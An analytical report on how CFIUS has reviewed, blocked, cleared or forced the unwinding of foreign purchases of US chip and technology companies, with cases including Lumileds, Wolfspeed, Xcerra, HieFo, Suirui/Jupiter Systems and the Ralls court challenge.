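| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices filed | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Withdrawn | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Withdrawn and refiled | 43 | 42 | 51 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned | 14 | 7 | 10 |
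| Presidential decisions | 0 | 2 | 2 |

CFIUS attributes three of the ten abandonments in 2025 to commercial reasons. In the other seven, either CFIUS could not find conditions that would resolve the risk or the parties refused the conditions it proposed. The two presidential decisions for that year appear to be the orders against Suirui and HieFo, which had already completed their purchases and so could not end the matter by withdrawing from a contract.

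The 207 notices include 37 that parties withdrew and refiled within the year, so they represent about 170 separate deals. CFIUS objections or presidential orders ended nine of those deals (about 5 percent).

Parties withdrew filings 555 times from 2016 to 2025, while presidents issued nine decisions. Comparing those figures exaggerates CFIUS's influence, because parties refiled most of the deals and a deal withdrawn twice counts twice. However, the law firm Wilson Sonsini found that parties eventually abandoned many of the deals they refiled in 2017, although CFIUS cleared some in a second or third round.

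Chinese investors seem to refile especially often. They filed 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country. But when CFIUS counts each deal only once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada rank highest. Canadian investors filed only 15 notices, so if the ranking covers notices alone, the 33 Chinese notices came from 15 deals at most.

### The first attempt to sell Lumileds

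Sanan was the second Chinese buyer that failed to acquire Lumileds. The first, a Chinese-led group called GO Scale Capital, agreed in March 2015 to buy 80.1 percent of the company from the Dutch company Philips for about $2.8 billion. Signs of trouble with regulators became public that October, according to LEDs Magazine (2016), and the parties abandoned the deal on January 22, 2016.

Philips (2016) said that it and GO Scale Capital had made extensive efforts to address CFIUS's "unforeseen" concerns. GSR Ventures, on the buyer's side, called them "unspecified" in *GO Scale Capital and Royal Philips Terminate Lumileds Purchase Agreement* (2016). CFIUS has never explained the concerns publicly.

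The usual guess is that CFIUS was concerned about gallium nitride. Lumileds grows thin layers of it to make LEDs, and Tom's Hardware points out that military radar also uses gallium nitride chips. The Aixtron order ten months later makes the guess more plausible, because Aixtron's machines grow the same kind of layers.

Philips later sold the stake to Apollo, an American investment firm, at a steep discount. The discount cannot be attributed entirely to the loss of the GO Scale deal, because the LED business could also have lost value in the meantime. Lumileds filed for bankruptcy in August 2022 and emerged 63 days later. Sanan and Inari then offered to buy the whole company for less than a tenth of what GO Scale had agreed to pay for four-fifths of it.

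The second refusal is harder to explain from public information. By then Lumileds mainly sold car lights, camera flashes and specialty lighting, and Sanan already made its own LED chips. CFIUS may have thought that Lumileds still had knowledge that Sanan lacked, or it may have become less willing to accept any Chinese purchase in this field.

### Wolfspeed and a German buyer

Deals with buyers from allied countries can also fail. In 2016 the German chip maker Infineon agreed to buy Wolfspeed, a division of the American company Cree, for $850 million. Wolfspeed made power and radio chips from silicon carbide and gallium nitride, along with the silicon carbide wafers that other chip makers need.

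In February 2017, CFIUS told Cree and Infineon that the sale of Cree's Wolfspeed unit to Infineon posed a national security risk, as *Chipmaker Infineon says US could block Wolfspeed deal* (2017) reported. A week after that report, Cree (2017) announced that the two companies had found no alternative that would address CFIUS's concerns.

CFIUS's likely concern is easier to identify here than in the Lumileds case. The law firm Akin Gump noted that Wolfspeed's radio transistors had passed reliability tests to NASA standards, and Wolfspeed had advertised them for the most critical aerospace, military and satellite systems. A German owner might have kept supplying the Pentagon, but it would have controlled a technology used in American radar. CFIUS could also have worried about Infineon's business in other countries, though neither company mentioned this.

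The two companies continued to do business after the refusal. In October 2026, Wolfspeed announced that it and Infineon had extended a long-term agreement for silicon carbide wafers and expanded it to a larger wafer size. Infineon can buy the material, but it does not control the factory or its methods.

### Xcerra's test equipment

Xcerra, a Massachusetts company, made machines that test finished chips. In April 2017 it agreed to be bought by Unic Capital Management for $10.25 a share, or about $580 million. Xcerra's merger filing named China's national chip fund as the sponsor. The fund also owned the leasing company that was to help finance the Aixtron bid.

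Unic transferred its rights to another Chinese investor, Hubei Xinyan, in August. Xcerra said that in December, after talks with CFIUS, the parties asked to withdraw and refile. They abandoned the deal in February 2018. The South China Morning Post reported that Xcerra told its shareholders CFIUS had indicated approval was "highly unlikely".

Xcerra did not make chips, so investors saw the deal as a test of how far objections to Chinese buyers extended. China Daily's *US blocks Chinese acquisition of chip equipment maker* (2018) cited unnamed sources who said the problem was Xcerra's customers, some of which supplied the US military. Engineers have to program a test machine for each chip, so the machine's owner might learn what a military chip does and how it fails. If the sources were right, CFIUS worried more about access to customers than about the machines.

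The failed sale cost Xcerra's shareholders little. The stock slipped to $9.70, 5 percent below the offer, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Microchip Tester Scraps Sale to Chinese Buyer* (2018). Within three months the American company Cohu agreed to buy Xcerra for about $796 million, a third more than the Chinese investors had offered.

### Western Digital's investor had another reason to leave

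In September 2015 Unisplendour, a company backed by the Chinese state, agreed to buy 15 percent of the American disk-drive maker Western Digital for $3.775 billion. The next month Western Digital agreed to buy the flash-memory chip maker SanDisk and planned to use Unisplendour's money for that purchase.

On February 22, 2016, CFIUS opened an investigation. The contract let either side cancel within 15 days if CFIUS investigated, and Unisplendour canceled the next day. CFIUS had not yet reached a conclusion, though commentators often count this as a deal it stopped.

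Western Digital's filing suggests a different motive for withdrawing. Unisplendour had promised to pay $92.50 a share for 40.8 million shares. Western Digital's stock was then trading at about $46, based on the value the filing gives for the new SanDisk terms. Unisplendour would therefore have paid roughly $1.9 billion more than the shares were worth, and the investigation allowed it to withdraw without a fee.

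Unisplendour may also have expected CFIUS to refuse. But it had such a strong commercial reason to cancel that the case is poor evidence of CFIUS's influence.

Western Digital's contract with SanDisk included alternative terms, with less cash and more stock, in case Unisplendour did not invest. Fortune (2016) reported that the value of the SanDisk purchase fell from $19 billion to $15.78 billion, partly because Western Digital's shares had fallen. A joint venture to sell Western Digital's storage systems in China, 51 percent owned by Unisplendour's side, went ahead as planned.

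### Fairchild refuses a higher bid

Some deals end before CFIUS reviews them. National Semiconductor bought Fairchild Semiconductor after Fujitsu withdrew in 1987, and later sold it. Fairchild was independent again by 2015, and that November it agreed to be bought by ON Semiconductor, an American rival, for $20 a share. A Chinese group made up of the state-owned China Resources Microelectronics and the private equity firm Hua Capital then offered $21.70 and later $22.

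Fairchild's board rejected the Chinese group's higher offer on February 16, 2016, a few weeks after the first Lumileds sale collapsed. The board saw a "non-negligible risk" that CFIUS would not approve the deal, according to FinanceAsia's *China chip hopes thwarted as Fairchild rejects bid*. The group had made a "hell or high water" commitment to win CFIUS approval, the law firm Paul Hastings noted. Such a commitment normally obliges a buyer to accept whatever conditions a regulator demands, but it does not help if CFIUS decides that no conditions would be enough.

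The group also offered to pay Fairchild $108 million if CFIUS refused to clear the deal. Fairchild reportedly wanted about $300 million, according to a Bloomberg column that AJOT republished. The board decided that $108 million was too little to justify risking ON's offer for another $2 a share.

A rough calculation supports the board. Fairchild had about 120 million shares, so the fee came to about 90 cents a share. The shares had traded at $14.14 before reports of a sale began. If they would have returned to that price after a refusal, and ON's $20 was certain, shareholders had a choice between $20 and a gamble that paid $22 if CFIUS approved and about $15, including the fee, if it did not. The gamble was worth taking only if the chance of approval was above 71 percent. A $300 million fee would have lowered that threshold to about 63 percent.

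The board could therefore have been right to refuse even if it thought approval was likely. ON's bid also needed approval from competition authorities, which lowers the threshold somewhat. But a CFIUS review would have taken months, and Fairchild might have lost customers and engineers while it waited.

### Who pays when CFIUS refuses

A fee that the buyer owes if regulators block a deal is called a reverse termination fee. These are the terms in the chip deals for which they are known:

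| Buyer and target | Approximate value | Fee for failure at CFIUS | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisplendour, 15% of Western Digital | $3.8 billion | None | 0% |
| GO Scale, 80.1% of Lumileds | $2.8 billion | None | 0% |
| China Resources and Hua, Fairchild | $2.6 billion | $108 million offered | 4% |
| Wise Road, Magnachip | $1.4 billion | $70.2 million | 5% |
| Infineon, Wolfspeed | $850 million | $12.5 million | 1.5% |
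| Hubei Xinyan, Xcerra | $580 million | $22.8 million in the contract; none paid | 4% |

The Xcerra entry draws on conflicting accounts. According to the National Law Review, the original contract required the buyer to pay $22.8 million if it failed to get CFIUS clearance, but Xcerra told shareholders that neither side would pay a fee. The deal ended by mutual agreement, which may explain the difference. The contract also let the buyer refuse any CFIUS condition that would materially harm Xcerra's main businesses, so Xcerra had less protection than the Chinese group offered Fairchild.

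The fees generally rose after the early failures. GO Scale agreed to no fee in March 2015, while Wise Road agreed to 5 percent in 2021. Six deals are too few to establish a trend, and Infineon's fee was probably low because a German buyer was expected to succeed. But sellers had learned from Lumileds that a Chinese buyer might fail after a year of trying, and a seller who expects that will want compensation or a higher price.

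### Chinese purchases that CFIUS cleared

CFIUS did not refuse every Chinese buyer in these years. It cleared at least four purchases of American chip or chip-equipment companies:

| Target | Products | Chinese buyer | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSI, California | Memory chips, many of them for cars | An investor group that included Hua Capital and Beijing state money | 2015 |
| OmniVision, California | Image sensors for cameras and phones | A group led by Hua Capital and two CITIC firms | 2016 |
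| Mattson, California | Tools that strip, etch and heat wafers | A fund of E-Town, owned by the Beijing city government | 2016 |
| Akrion, Pennsylvania | Tools that clean wafers | NAURA, a state-controlled equipment maker | 2018 |

OmniVision was much the largest, at $1.9 billion according to Vision Systems Design. Mattson cost about $300 million and Akrion about $15 million.

State ownership does not explain why these deals succeeded. A city government owned Mattson's buyer, and a state-controlled group owned Akrion's. Both buyers had closer government ties than Canyon Bridge, the private equity firm that failed to acquire Lattice. Hua Capital had already completed its purchase of OmniVision when Fairchild's board judged its next bid too risky.

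Timing explains more, since three of the four purchases closed between December 2015 and May 2016, before Obama's order on Aixtron and before Washington grew more opposed to Chinese chip investment. The exception is Akrion, whose purchase NAURA completed in January 2018, under President Trump, a month before Xcerra's buyer gave up its bid.

The products probably mattered too. Phone cameras and ordinary memory chips have large civilian markets, and chip makers could buy cleaning tools from much bigger Japanese companies. Mattson also had larger competitors. If a new owner had cut off any of these products, American customers could have switched suppliers with some inconvenience. But Xcerra had larger competitors as well, so the availability of substitutes cannot fully explain the outcomes. If the unnamed sources were right about Xcerra's military customers, CFIUS may have been willing to let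 a Chinese owner acquire a toolmaker's technology but not its access to sensitive buyers.

The Mattson clearance looks the most questionable today. Mattson's parent, now called Beijing E-Town Semiconductor, makes equipment in Beijing, California and Germany, and listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2025. The purchase gave a company founded with city money an established product line and the engineers behind it, while the United States was trying to limit China's ability to make advanced chips.

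In 2022 the American company Applied Materials sued Mattson, a smaller rival, accusing it of hiring away engineers who took confidential designs with them. Applied also drew attention to Mattson's Chinese state ownership. An American-owned Mattson could have recruited the same engineers, but state ownership made the alleged theft more serious because the designs could have reached Mattson's parent, a Chinese equipment maker.

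CFIUS would probably judge the Mattson deal differently now. Since Biden's 2022 order, it has had to consider what technology the buyer's country would gain, even if American customers can buy elsewhere. In 2016 it may have focused on whether the United States could do without Mattson, which it probably could.

### What outsiders cannot count

The number of semiconductor notices (16 in 2023, 4 in 2024 and 17 in 2025) is a poor measure of how many chip deals foreign buyers attempted, because parties sometimes file more than once for the same deal. Lattice's buyer, for example, filed three times for one purchase. If parties to chip deals refiled as often as other parties, the 17 notices in 2025 came from about 14 deals. If they refiled more often, as the difficulty of chip cases suggests, there were fewer deals.

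The industrial machinery group, which covers wafer-processing tools, had only 2, 2 and 3 notices in those years, and it also includes makers of machines for other industries, such as food processing and printing. Makers of test equipment like Xcerra's may be in a third group, with measuring instruments. CFIUS normally uses the code that the parties supply, and a company that designs chips but owns no factory could reasonably describe itself as an engineering or research business.

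CFIUS does not publish outcomes by industry, so nobody outside the government can calculate how often it clears chip deals. The law also requires it to keep what the parties tell it confidential, including the fact that they filed. Most of what is known about abandoned deals comes from the companies. A listed company has to tell its shareholders when a large sale fails, but two private companies can drop a deal without announcing it. Foreign purchases of small, privately owned toolmakers are therefore the most likely to be missing from the public record.

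The companies may not know exactly why a deal failed, because CFIUS can withhold classified reasons from them. That may be why GO Scale's side called the concerns about Lumileds unspecified. Companies also have reasons to blame CFIUS. A seller looking for another buyer would rather not blame its own business, and a buyer may have had second thoughts about the price.

The annual figures leave out deals that ended before anyone filed. Fairchild's board rejected the Chinese offer because of CFIUS, but CFIUS never had a transaction to review, so its counts exclude the bid. The counts also exclude foreign investors who saw the Lumileds or Xcerra deals fail and never made an offer.

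## Finding and unwinding deals that have already closed

A buyer can avoid a refusal, at least for a time, by closing a deal without telling CFIUS. This is legal unless a filing was mandatory. But Section 721 sets no deadline for opening a review. Former officials have told Congress that a deal without safe harbor stays "open to executive branch scrutiny permanently", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026).

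The usual remedy after closing is divestiture, a forced sale of the business. Both Section 721 orders that President Trump issued between his return to office in January 2025 and April 2026 required divestiture. One concerned a chip factory in California, and the other led to the government's first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under that section.

### How CFIUS finds deals that nobody filed

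A Treasury team looks for these non-notified transactions. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, leads came from other agencies, classified reporting, news stories, commercial databases, congressional notifications, public tips and companies that reported themselves. The Treasury publishes an email address where anyone, including a competitor or former employee, can send tips.

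Very few leads result in a filing:

| Stage in 2025 | Number of deals |
|---|---|
| Identified as possible non-notified transactions | Thousands |
| Investigated to decide whether to open an inquiry | 90 |
| Made the subject of an official inquiry | 62 |
| Asked to file | 9 |

In two more cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it made a formal request. The year before, CFIUS looked into 98 non-notified deals and requested 12 filings, according to The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business.

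CFIUS requested about one filing for every seven official inquiries in 2025. It does not say how the other inquiries ended. Some deals may have fallen outside its jurisdiction or posed little risk, and some inquiries may still be open. The figures also don't show how many risky deals CFIUS never noticed.

The Treasury begins an inquiry by asking about the buyer, the business and the terms of the deal. CFIUS can compel answers with a subpoena. If it concludes that it has jurisdiction and that the deal may raise security concerns, it can ask the parties to file a full notice. They gain little by refusing, because CFIUS can open a review without them. The review follows the normal timetable, but the buyer already has the company's files and employees.

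Even publicly disclosed deals can escape attention. The seller of the California chip factory announced the sale, and the buyer in the other case disclosed its purchase in a Chinese securities filing before closing. Jim Secreto, a former CFIUS official, told The Wire China that the private sector "rolls the dice all the time" on whether CFIUS will contact it.

### HieFo buys a discontinued chip business

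On April 30, 2024, EMCORE announced that it had sold its indium phosphide chip business to HieFo, a new company, for $2.92 million. HieFo also took over some liabilities. The sale included equipment, contracts, intellectual property, inventory and the assets of a wafer factory in Alhambra, California. EMCORE no longer considered the business central and had already discontinued it.

HieFo was incorporated in Delaware, and the purchase was a management buyout. Its chief executive and co-founder, Genzao Zhang, had been EMCORE's vice president of engineering, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blocks HieFo from acquiring Emcore chip assets over national security concerns*. Fenwick's *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns* says the company rehired important scientists, engineers and operators. PIC Magazine's *HieFo indium phosphide fab resumes production* reported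 that HieFo had restarted the factory on August 23, 2024, and had developed a new chip design.

Indium phosphide is useful because it emits light efficiently at wavelengths that travel well through glass fiber, while silicon emits light poorly. Data centers use fiber to connect their machines to each other and to other sites. A transceiver at each end of a fiber converts between electrical signals and light.

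HieFo makes two kinds of light source for transceivers. Its gain chips produce the light inside adjustable-wavelength (tunable) lasers. These lasers are used in coherent links, which carry data in both the phase and the strength of the light wave. HieFo also makes distributed feedback lasers for simpler links that vary only the light's strength. The new design was for transceivers that carry 1.6 trillion bits per second.

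Large AI systems depend on these parts, even though the parts do no computing. Training a large model can involve thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, and slow connections would leave expensive processors idle.

The U.S. Treasury cited two potential risks in the HieFo case: access to know-how and the diversion of chips away from the United States. It did not accuse HieFo of passing technology to anyone or refusing an American order.

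The supply risk probably grew after the purchase. HieFo had bought a discontinued line, so there was little production to divert until it restarted the factory. Demand from AI data centers then made this kind of capacity more valuable. In June 2026 the American company Coherent signed a letter of intent for up to $50 million in federal money to expand an indium phosphide factory in Texas, according to Compound Semiconductor's *$50m Chips Act funding for Coherent InP fab expansion*. The site had already received $20 million from a Texas state fund and a local development corporation. The federal money would add the kind of capacity that EMCORE had given up two years earlier.

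HieFo filed with CFIUS only after the non-notified team had investigated the purchase. On January 2, 2026, Trump ordered HieFo to sell what it had bought. He found that an unnamed Chinese citizen controlled the company, which made it a foreign person despite its Delaware incorporation.

### The order, step by step

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* (2026). Its main steps were:

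| When | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| From January 2 | HieFo had to keep outsiders away from the factory, products, computer systems and nonpublic technical information, unless CFIUS approved their access |
| Within 7 days | HieFo had to introduce any controls CFIUS considered necessary to enforce this freeze |
| Every week | HieFo had to certify that it was complying, describe its progress toward a sale and give a timeline |
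| On reasonable notice | HieFo had to let officials into its US premises to copy records, inspect systems and interview staff |
| At least 30 days before a sale | HieFo had to name the buyer, and CFIUS could object |
| Within 180 days | HieFo had to give up everything it had bought, wherever located |
| Immediately after the sale | HieFo had to certify that it had completed the sale and had destroyed or transferred all the intellectual property, including copies |
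| Within 90 days of that certificate | CFIUS had to finish its checks and confirm the divestiture in writing |

Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) calculated that HieFo's 180-day limit would end on July 1, though CFIUS could extend it. HieFo could not move assets or reorganize itself in ways that would obstruct the sale. CFIUS could require audits at no cost to the government, and the Attorney General could go to court if HieFo disobeyed.

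The freeze on access kept out people who did not work for HieFo, but it did not stop the company's own staff from using the technology. A complete ban would have closed the factory. Still, if the controlling shareholder worked there, that person could have kept the access that worried the government, unless CFIUS used its power to impose further controls.

CFIUS also had to make sure that HieFo did not sell to someone close to the company. It could consider whether a buyer's owners were US citizens and whether they had family, financial or employment ties to HieFo or its officers. But the order did not treat the Americans on HieFo's board as affiliates under the ownership ban, so one of them could apparently have bought the business if CFIUS had not objected.

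Unwinding a deal can mean selling the business to someone other than the original seller. EMCORE had left the chip business, and Velocity One had bought EMCORE in February 2025, according to EMCORE's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines*. HieFo therefore needed a new buyer.

### Semtech buys HieFo

On March 3, 2026, about four months before the original 180-day deadline in July, the Californian semiconductor company Semtech announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash (Semtech, 2026). CFIUS had reviewed the sale and had not objected. Semtech planned to hire more people and expand production at the Alhambra factory.

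The announcement came 60 days after the order. Unless CFIUS shortened the 30-day wait, HieFo must have named Semtech as its intended buyer by about February 1. That would be very fast if talks began only after Trump signed the order, so the two companies may have started earlier.

Semtech paid more than eleven times what HieFo had paid EMCORE less than two years earlier. Not all of the difference was profit, because HieFo had taken on liabilities and restarted the factory. But the order that required the owners to sell did not require them to give up the proceeds. If other buyers expect a similar result, the risk of a forced sale will do little to discourage them from closing without filing. The risk would discourage them more if they expected the business to lose value or the investigation to drive customers away.

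### Suirui and Jupiter Systems

Jupiter Systems, based in Hayward, California, makes processors and software that display many video feeds on a wall of screens. It has about 30 employees and has sold its products to every branch of the US military. Jupiter is not a chip company, but its case shows what happens when a foreign owner misses the deadline to sell.

Suirui, a Beijing videoconferencing company, bought Jupiter from the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn for $7.5 million. A person familiar with the purchase told The Wire China that Suirui thought the deal was too small, and CFIUS compliance potentially too expensive, to justify a filing. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service give these dates:

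| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2020 | Suirui completed the purchase without filing |
| March 2024 | CFIUS asked the companies to file a notice |
| October 2024 | They filed |
| December 2024 | CFIUS identified national security risks |
| January 2025 | CFIUS rejected the notice because the companies had answered questions late |
| April 7, 2025 | The Treasury opened a review without a new filing |
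| July 8, 2025 | Trump ordered Suirui to sell within 120 days |
| February 3, 2026 | The deadline passed after two extensions |
| February 9, 2026 | The Justice Department sued |
| May 26, 2026 | A federal court put Jupiter under the control of a receiver |

CFIUS feared that someone could tamper with Jupiter's products to read government data or disable critical systems. Suirui's investors added to the concern. China Mobile, a state-owned company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, held 8.9 percent of Suirui, according to a CFIUS letter described by The Wire China. The Congressional Research Service adds that a listed military company with an indirect interest in Suirui could appoint one of its directors.

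CFIUS first tried to let Suirui remain Jupiter's owner. It proposed limiting Suirui to a passive role, restricting its access to Jupiter's products and data, reserving the top jobs for US citizens, and requiring independent cybersecurity audits. Jupiter would also have had to disclose its foreign ownership publicly. The companies rejected these terms and stopped talking to CFIUS in January 2025. By the 2025 review, CFIUS had decided that only abandoning the deal would be enough.

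After the July order, Suirui had to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. Shu Cheng, its chief executive, told US officials by email that Suirui promptly reported each meeting with them to the Chinese authorities. Jupiter's senior director of operations, Matt Pestana, testified that Suirui did not think Beijing would approve a sale to an American company. Jupiter held unsuccessful talks with at least three companies from the United Arab Emirates.

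According to court filings, Suirui rejected an offer of less than $10.5 million from the American company NanoLumens. NanoLumens' chief executive described the contact as "limited exploratory discussions" that never became formal negotiations. Even by his account, Suirui had at least one possible American buyer and did not reach a sale.

HieFo had an easier task than Suirui. It was an American company selling an American factory to another American company, and demand for its products was rising quickly. Suirui's headquarters, shareholders and regulators were in China. The same kind of order can therefore take two months or much longer to carry out, depending on whether another government can obstruct it.

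Delay also threatened the company the order was supposed to protect. Jupiter once told US officials that it had enough cash for only two more weeks. In October 2025, Pestana told them that the Air Force had suspended purchases because of the order. A customer worried about foreign ownership may stop buying, which makes the company less attractive to the American owner it needs.

### The first suit to enforce a presidential order

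The Justice Department asked the court to order Suirui to sell and, until then, to hand Jupiter to an independent manager. It argued mainly that Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the President's findings and that Suirui had missed the deadline. Both companies accepted those two points.

They argued instead that the government had denied them due process, the fair procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes property. CFIUS had given them a summary of its evidence, but they wanted the unclassified record itself. They also said the government had not shown that Suirui had harmed national security in the years since it bought Jupiter, and that a receiver would damage the company.

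The Justice Department replied that the district court could not consider the due process defense because the statute requires challenges to be filed in a different court. Judge Amir Ali disagreed, holding that nothing in Section 721 prevents a company from raising constitutional defenses when the government sues it. But he rejected the companies' defense because CFIUS's letters had disclosed its concerns and its unclassified evidence, and the companies had been able to respond. Another company facing such a suit can still try the defense with different facts.

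Ali also accepted that Suirui's continued control posed an imminent risk. The companies had a reasonable objection. Pestana told the court that part of the Defense Department bought Jupiter processors for a military installation in December 2025 and again in March 2026, while Suirui still owned Jupiter. These purchases suggest that some military officials were comfortable with the temporary controls, but they do not prove that the controls would have worked indefinitely. Ali also noted that Suirui had already had extensive opportunities to sell.

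The receiver is Bradley Sharp of Development Specialists, according to Jupiter Systems (2026). A receiver runs a company under a court's supervision and seeks the court's approval for major decisions. Mathur-Ashton reported on May 29 that the companies had appealed the injunction and receiver order (*Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*, 2026). In June, Suirui's lawyers asked the court to remove Sharp and end the receivership.

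Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (July 2, 2026) described the receivership as temporary, lasting until the divestiture is complete. The ruling took control of Jupiter from Suirui, but it did not decide the whole case or transfer the company to a permanent owner. It came more than six years after Suirui bought Jupiter and more than six months after the original deadline for selling it.

### What a forced sale can recover

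A forced sale works best against the threat to supply. HieFo no longer decides who gets the chips made in Alhambra, and Semtech has a commercial reason to make more of them. The sale also transferred the patents, contracts and equipment, which ended any plan the previous owners may have had to move production abroad.

Know-how is much harder to recover, partly because engineers cannot destroy what they remember. HieFo had to certify that it had destroyed or transferred its copies of the intellectual property, and CFIUS could audit its systems. An audit can find a forgotten server or a set of design files, but it cannot prove that nobody kept a copy at home, and the order let officials inspect premises only in the United States.

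Much of the knowledge in this case predated the purchase. Zhang had worked at EMCORE before he helped found HieFo, and no sale could undo what he learned there. Under the Defense Department's rule for judging risk, officials should not count that knowledge as a danger created by the deal. But ownership also gave HieFo's controlling shareholder the company records, the combined knowledge of the rehired staff and authority over their new work. The order ended that authority after about 22 months, but it could not erase what the shareholder had learned during that time.

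Accounts conflict on whether Suirui tried to get Jupiter's technical data. Jupiter's former chief executive, Sidney Rittenberg Jr., told The Wire China that Shu had asked for the company's software code and sales data and that he had refused. Justin Shong, head of sales until 2024, said Suirui gained access to Jupiter's entire system after Rittenberg left. Pestana told the court that Suirui had monitored the finances but had not tried to get engineering, software or technical data.

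None of these witnesses is entirely disinterested. Rittenberg resigned after Shu demoted him, Shong describes himself as loyal to Rittenberg, and Pestana worked for the company the government was suing. A CFIUS official declined to say in court whether there had been a breach through Jupiter's products, because the answer would involve classified information.

A new American owner of Jupiter would not get some of what Suirui built while it owned the company. Suirui revived a Jupiter subsidiary in Shenzhen, which grew from no staff in 2020 to 33 people by 2023, mostly in hardware research and development, and applied for 11 Chinese patents. The companies told CFIUS that most of these employees could not see Jupiter's software code. Trump's order requires Jupiter to give up any interest in assets or operations that its Asian subsidiaries acquired or created after Suirui bought it. This separates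 Jupiter from a possible source of Chinese influence, but the Shenzhen engineers keep any expertise they gained from working with Jupiter.

A review before closing would have avoided these problems with know-how, but it might not have saved the factory. EMCORE had discontinued the business, and its engineers could have scattered if CFIUS had blocked HieFo in 2024 and no other buyer had appeared. Instead, HieFo rehired them and restarted production, and the United States ended up with a working indium phosphide factory under American ownership. CFIUS could not have counted on that result when the deal closed.

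## Challenging a decision in court

A buyer who loses before CFIUS or the President can sue, but Section 721 sharply limits what a court can review. Judges cannot review the President's decision to suspend or prohibit a deal, or his findings that the buyer might threaten national security and that other laws are inadequate. A court therefore cannot decide whether the evidence against a chip buyer was sound.

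The bar on judicial review does not mention constitutional claims, such as a complaint that the government took property without a fair procedure. It also covers only the President's actions, so in principle a company can still argue that CFIUS exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily, for example by issuing an unjustified interim order. No court has decided such a claim on its merits.

Since 2018, anyone challenging an action or finding under Section 721 has had to file in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), without first going through a trial court. If the judges need classified evidence, the government shows it to them privately and the company never sees it. The judge in the Jupiter Systems case held that the filing rule does not stop an owner from raising constitutional defenses when the government sues to force a sale.

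### Ralls and the Oregon wind farms

Only one company, Ralls, has won a ruling against a presidential order under Section 721. Ralls was a Delaware corporation that belonged to two Chinese executives of the Sany Group, a Chinese machinery maker. It looked for American sites where it could demonstrate Sany's wind turbines to US customers. In March 2012 it bought four companies that held the land rights, permits and power contracts for small wind farms in Oregon.

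Three of the four sites were within seven miles of restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training and bombing practice, and the fourth was inside it. Ralls moved the fourth wind farm at the Navy's request, but the new site was still inside the restricted airspace. Ralls pointed out that other developers had put foreign-made turbines in the same airspace, and the government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines were nearby.

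Ralls filed with CFIUS on June 28, three months after closing. On July 25 CFIUS ordered it to stop construction, stay off the sites and remove its stored equipment within five days. An amended order on August 2 also barred Ralls from selling the companies until it had removed everything, including concrete foundations, and given CFIUS a chance to object to the buyer. CFIUS did not explain the threat in either order.

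Ralls sued in September. On September 28, President Obama prohibited the purchase and gave Ralls 90 days to sell. It also had 14 days to clear the sites, according to the text published by the White House.

The district court dismissed the whole case in two stages in 2013. It held that the claims against CFIUS were moot because the President's order had revoked CFIUS's order. It also held that Ralls had no constitutionally protected property interest because it had bought the companies without seeking clearance, knowing that the President might object.

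### What the D.C. Circuit decided

In July 2014, the D.C. Circuit reversed both rulings in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). The government had argued that the ban on judicial review of the President's "actions" covered everything he did under the statute, including his choice to tell Ralls nothing. The judges read the ban more narrowly, as covering his final decision to prohibit the deal but not the procedure that preceded it.

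Courts require "clear and convincing" evidence before concluding that Congress meant to bar constitutional claims, and the judges found none. They relied on earlier cases involving statutes with similar wording. In one, a Micronesian seeking compensation for wartime injuries complained that a claims commission had used secret evidence against him. The court heard his complaint even though the statute made the commission's decisions final and unreviewable.

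The government also argued that supervising the President was a job for Congress, which receives reports on these cases. The judges replied that an annual report after the event could not replace a court's usual review of whether the government had followed a fair procedure.

The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls fully owned the four companies under state law from the day it closed the purchase. The government could not weaken that right by warning that it might later take the property away, and Ralls had not given it up by closing before it filed with CFIUS. Due process therefore entitled Ralls, before the President acted, to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence, and an opportunity to rebut that evidence. The government did not dispute that it had provided neither the evidence nor the opportunity.

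The judges also revived the claims against CFIUS, which went back to the district court, according to the law firm Skadden (2014). An interim order lasts only until the President acts, at most about 90 days under the deadlines of the time. If each presidential decision ended the lawsuit, no court would ever rule on such an order.

### What Ralls did and did not get

That November the district court ordered CFIUS to hand over its unclassified material and to list anything it withheld as privileged. Ralls could then respond in writing, and CFIUS would send the President a new recommendation. The prohibition stayed in force throughout. The law firm Wiley, in *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, doubted that the documents would give Ralls enough information to answer the government's real concerns.

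The court also refused to let Ralls sell the wind farm companies for $50,000, when their assets were worth about $6 million. The low price raised doubt about whether the buyer was independent.

The two sides settled in November 2015, more than three years after the order. Welitzkin (2015), in *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS*, reported that Ralls still had to sell, but could choose a buyer to whom the government had previously objected. Chinese state television identified the buyer as Xiuexin Tang, whom fDi Intelligence described as an Atlanta physician. The government also acknowledged that it had not objected to some of Ralls's other purchases. The parties did not publish the terms, so it is unclear whether Ralls received any money.

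The government had a good chance of winning in the end, since no judge had questioned its view of the threat. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggested that the government settled to avoid a ruling on whether CFIUS could issue orders without the President. Many private lawyers doubted that CFIUS could, and the threat of an order gave it leverage in negotiating conditions. Congress largely removed that doubt in 2018. Section 721 now expressly lets CFIUS suspend a pending deal during a review and impose interim conditions on a completed one.

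The settlement also ended a civil action that, as the law firm Stoel Rives reported in 2014, the United States had begun in order to force the sale of the wind farms. That report is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's description of its 2026 case over Jupiter Systems as the first of its kind, though the Ralls action never produced a ruling on enforcement.

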